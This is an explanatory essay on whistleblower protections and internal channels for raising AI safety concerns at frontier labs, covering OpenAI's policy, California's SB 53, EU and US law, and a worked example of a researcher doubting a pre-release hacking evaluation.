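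AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any leading lab's, and found that it at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But the policy offers no appeal and doesn't make clear how independent the compliance team is from executives. It is also unclear whether an employee could enforce the promise of no retaliation in court, beyond what the law already guarantees, because most American technology companies can dismiss staff without giving a reason.

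Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a planned product. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that colleagues decide for themselves whether it was.

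AIWI warns staff that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally, and advises them to see a lawyer before they report. The figure makes internal reporting look more dangerous than it is, because most people report internally first and an employer can't punish someone it doesn't know about. The advice is still sensible for a serious accusation. But consulting a lawyer before telling a manager about an ordinary doubt over a test would be a sign that something had already gone badly wrong.

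### The law in December 2026

California has long protected employees who report a violation of any law to a government agency or within their company (Institute for Law & AI, 2025). But a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken a law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter in June 2024.

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap. It protects an employee who reasonably believes that a developer has broken the Act, or that its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public by posing a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a colleague with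 the power to investigate or fix the problem.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their officers and directors every quarter. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy mentioned neither the updates nor the briefings, though the company may provide both in practice.

SB 53 protects only employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A product engineer who discovers a dangerous fault might not qualify, although OpenAI appears to let all its staff use its anonymous line. The law doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or private evaluators. It may not protect a company-wide post either,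 since most readers have no authority to fix the problem. Legal protection is therefore strongest for candor with a few officials and weakest for wider discussion, in which a colleague on another team might recognise the problem.

The EU's AI Act extended the existing whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act from August 2026. The directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to run a confidential internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. It covers staff, contractors, former employees and job applicants. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an inadequate safety test could be a breach. But a researcher dismissed in San Francisco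 probably couldn't rely on European law to get her job back.

The United States has no federal equivalent. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would forbid employers to punish staff for reporting AI security weaknesses or violations. Failing to respond to a substantial danger to the public would count as a violation, even if no other law forbade it. The bill tracker wtfvote.us lists no action since the bill went to committee on the day it was introduced. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill's sponsor, Chuck Grassley, welcomed a letter of support from 22 groups. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

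Federal law can discourage employees from being candid inside their company. As AIWI explains, the Supreme Court has held that the main protections for people who report financial misconduct don't cover someone who tells only her employer and not the Securities and Exchange Commission. This gives a cautious employee a reason to go to the government before her boss has a chance to fix the problem.

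A draft Senate bill would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on its final wording, it could remove SB 53's protections without replacing them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October, after OpenAI had dismissed the three safety researchers, 20 House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers. Their letter put political pressure on the company but gave its staff no new rights.

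### Comparing the options

Labs have other ways to limit exposure besides formal reporting channels, and most staff will use those far more often.

| Option | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller audience | Fewer people can leak, and readers know the context | Fewer people can spot a flaw or connect two weak signals |
| Spoken discussion | There is no text to forward | Nobody can later check who warned whom, unless someone takes notes |
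| Anonymous staff survey | Managers see how common a worry is without seeing who has it | Details can identify the writer, and follow-up is difficult |
| Review under legal privilege | Opponents in a lawsuit usually can't obtain discussions with lawyers | The lawyers act for the company, and few colleagues see the findings |
| Disappearing messages | Hackers and later readers find less | Screenshots survive, and the sender can't prove that she gave a warning |
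| Confidential interviews by outside evaluators | Managers don't learn who said what | Secrets reach more people, and the company sets the terms of access |
| Internal audit team | Someone outside the project can check the records without taking them out of the company | The auditors still work for the company |
| Planned publication of disagreements | A leak reveals little that is new | People may write their objections for the public |

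Surveys can reveal widespread worries but are poor at revealing those held by only a few experts. Suppose 12 of a lab's 500 researchers worked on a safety test, and nine of them think it was too weak. If nobody else objects, a survey of all 500 will show about 2% dissatisfaction, which is easy to overlook. Reporting the team's results separately would show 75%, but its manager would then know that most of the team had criticised the test. A lab could have someone outside the team's chain of command read the results for small groups.

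Legal privilege protects the company more than the employee. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege can cover what employees tell their company's lawyers. But it belongs to the company, which can waive it and give an employee's words to prosecutors. It protects only the conversation, so a court can still ask her what she saw. AIWI says that OpenAI hasn't ruled out using privilege to withhold discussions of an employee's report, which could make it harder for her to prove retaliation. Privilege can also fail, as it did for some of Meta's research documents in Washington.

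Disappearing messages are a poor choice for decisions about risk, because a lab that expects a lawsuit has to stop deleting relevant messages. In 2023, a US federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employee chats it should have kept for litigation.

An internal audit team can read test results and ask difficult questions without sending secrets outside the company. It is more independent if it reports to the board rather than to the executives whose work it checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave seven of 12 companies a score of zero for involving internal auditors, based on their published safety plans. Some of the seven may have auditors whom the plans don't mention.

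A lab can instead plan to publish its internal disagreements. American law already requires the Food and Drug Administration to do something similar. When the agency approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish a summary that notes disagreements within the review team and how it resolved them. A lab could likewise state that two of nine reviewers opposed a release, give their reasons and explain why it went ahead. A reporter who obtained the internal version would then have much less new information to report.

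But the Federal Reserve's experience suggests that people who expect publication will prepare better and object less. A lab could reduce that effect by publishing only the final written objections, without names, and keeping the earlier discussion private. The published objections would still give plaintiffs proof that the lab knew about a danger, so its lawyers might press reviewers to tone them down.

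### Why staff hold back from outside reviewers

An interview with an outside evaluator seems to solve several of these problems at once, because the evaluator has no power to dismiss anyone and may know enough to understand a technical doubt. Employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers, according to research cited in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. But the paper also gives several reasons why staff may withhold or alter what they tell a reviewer:

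- They may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or believe that nothing will change.
- They may want to protect their pay. If everyone gains from a release or a rising share price, a whole team may keep quiet, and one experiment that the paper cites found that shared rewards can lead groups to lie together.
- They may worry about the law. A report showing that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could help someone sue it, and an employee may not know whether her confidentiality agreement lets her answer.

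Oversight, and not only leaks, can drive people to speak elsewhere. The paper warns that if reviewers read internal messages, staff may move sensitive discussions to channels the reviewers can't trace.

It recommends anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers, and a clear explanation from managers of what staff may share. Giving that explanation takes little effort, and it addresses the dismissed OpenAI researchers' complaint about unclear rules. A lab could give each interviewee a signed statement allowing her to answer any question from the reviewer, with a short list of exceptions such as security keys.

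Anonymity depends partly on how many people the reviewer interviews. If she interviews three members of a 12-person team and then reports that someone doubts the team's test, the manager has three suspects. If she interviews all 12, anyone on the team could be the source, and nobody stands out for having agreed to talk.

The paper's suggestion of bonuses for compliance and penalties for breaches is riskier. A team that loses money when a reviewer finds a breach has more reason to hide it. A bonus for reporting problems early would be safer than one for having none.

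Compliance reviews are also narrow, because they check whether a company follows its own safety framework and not whether the framework is good enough. If a researcher thinks her team ran the required test correctly but the test is too easy, her concern may fall outside the review's scope.

### One doubt, four routes

Suppose a lab plans to release a model in ten working days. Its rules allow the release only if tests can rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above 10% on a dangerous hacking task. The model has failed all 50 attempts. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 50 failures would be (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is 5.8%. The lab can therefore rule out any rate above 5.8% with 95% confidence, so the model meets the requirement.

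A researcher suspects that a software fault cut 30 of those attempts short. If she is right, only 20 attempts are sound, the limit rises to 13.9%, and the model no longer passes. She is one of 12 people who worked on the test and one of three who have opened the detailed logs.

| Route | Who learns of it | What record remains | Who can be identified | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide post | Potentially all 5,000 staff, and outsiders if it leaks | The full post and replies, which a court can demand | The researcher, by name | Nobody in particular, though silence would look bad |
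| Six-person meeting | The head of release and four others | Whatever the notes include, perhaps one line | The researcher, to the five others | The head of release, in the room |
| Anonymous channel | Compliance staff and the experts they consult | A case file with restricted access | Officially nobody, but the details point to three people | The compliance team, though perhaps not before the release |
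| Evaluator's interview | The evaluator, then whoever reads the report | The evaluator's notes and report | The researcher, to the evaluator, and managers may guess | The company, if its agreement with the evaluator requires a reply |

The post is the only route likely to reach a colleague on another team who has seen the same fault, but it is also the most likely to leak.

The meeting is the fastest way to reach someone who can delay the release, but the notes may say only "evaluation results discussed".

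The anonymous channel gives her only limited protection, because she can't describe the fault without revealing that she has read the logs. If she leaves out the details, nobody can check her claim. The channel may also be too slow. Under OpenAI's policy, compliance staff would tell her when they had finished, but they have no deadline, and even the monthly updates that SB 53 requires could arrive after the release. At Anthropic, the anonymous channel would cover her doubt only if the faulty test might breach the Responsible Scaling Policy, though she could ask about that informally first.

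An evaluator with access to the logs could check the fault independently, so the identity of the person reporting it would matter much less. But an evaluator who comes once a year will probably not be there in the right ten days. If the person reporting the fault waits for the interview, the model may already be in use.

She could use more than one channel. She could ask the whole company whether anyone has seen the testing software end runs early, without mentioning the model or the release. That question needs a large audience and would be of little interest to the press if it leaked. She could then take her judgement about the release to the small meeting, and ask the head of release to record her objection and a written answer in the release file, where evaluators who join later could read both. This works only if her manager tolerates being asked for a written answer, so the anonymous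 channel remains useful as a fallback.

### Secrecy and wrongdoing

Almost every option that protects a worried researcher could also protect an executive who ignored her. A small meeting, a privileged review or a confidential file keeps her concern from reporters, but also from customers, regulators and the public, who may bear the risk. If the head of release hears about a fault and goes ahead anyway, a lab that guards its information well could keep the decision secret for years. On this view, leaks are sometimes the only check on a company, and a lab that makes them rarer may become less accountable to outsiders even if its staff speak more candidly to each other.

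A reporting system can disclose a problem while keeping confidential the name of the person who raised it. NASA does this with pilots' reports by removing names and publishing the facts. A lab could do the same if reports went to someone outside management, such as a board committee, an evaluator or a regulator, who could demand an answer by a set date and publish the problem if none came. Researchers could then speak frankly without being named in the press, and executives couldn't suppress their reports.

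*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended both whistleblower protections and legal safe harbors for outside evaluators. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish a yearly report with anonymized totals of the disclosures the office has reviewed. The totals will help the public see whether people use the channel, but they won't include details such as which model had a faulty test.

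Each kind of outsider currently has a limitation. A regulator can demand answers but may have few staff who can interpret evaluation logs. Evaluators have that expertise, but they usually depend on the company for access and could lose it by publishing too much. A board committee has authority over executives but may hear about risk mainly from them.

Staff also have to believe that they are allowed to talk to the outsider. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith to a government body, but its policy contains no similar promise for conversations with private safety organisations. After the dismissals of October 2026, a researcher there might reasonably want such a promise in writing before agreeing to an interview.
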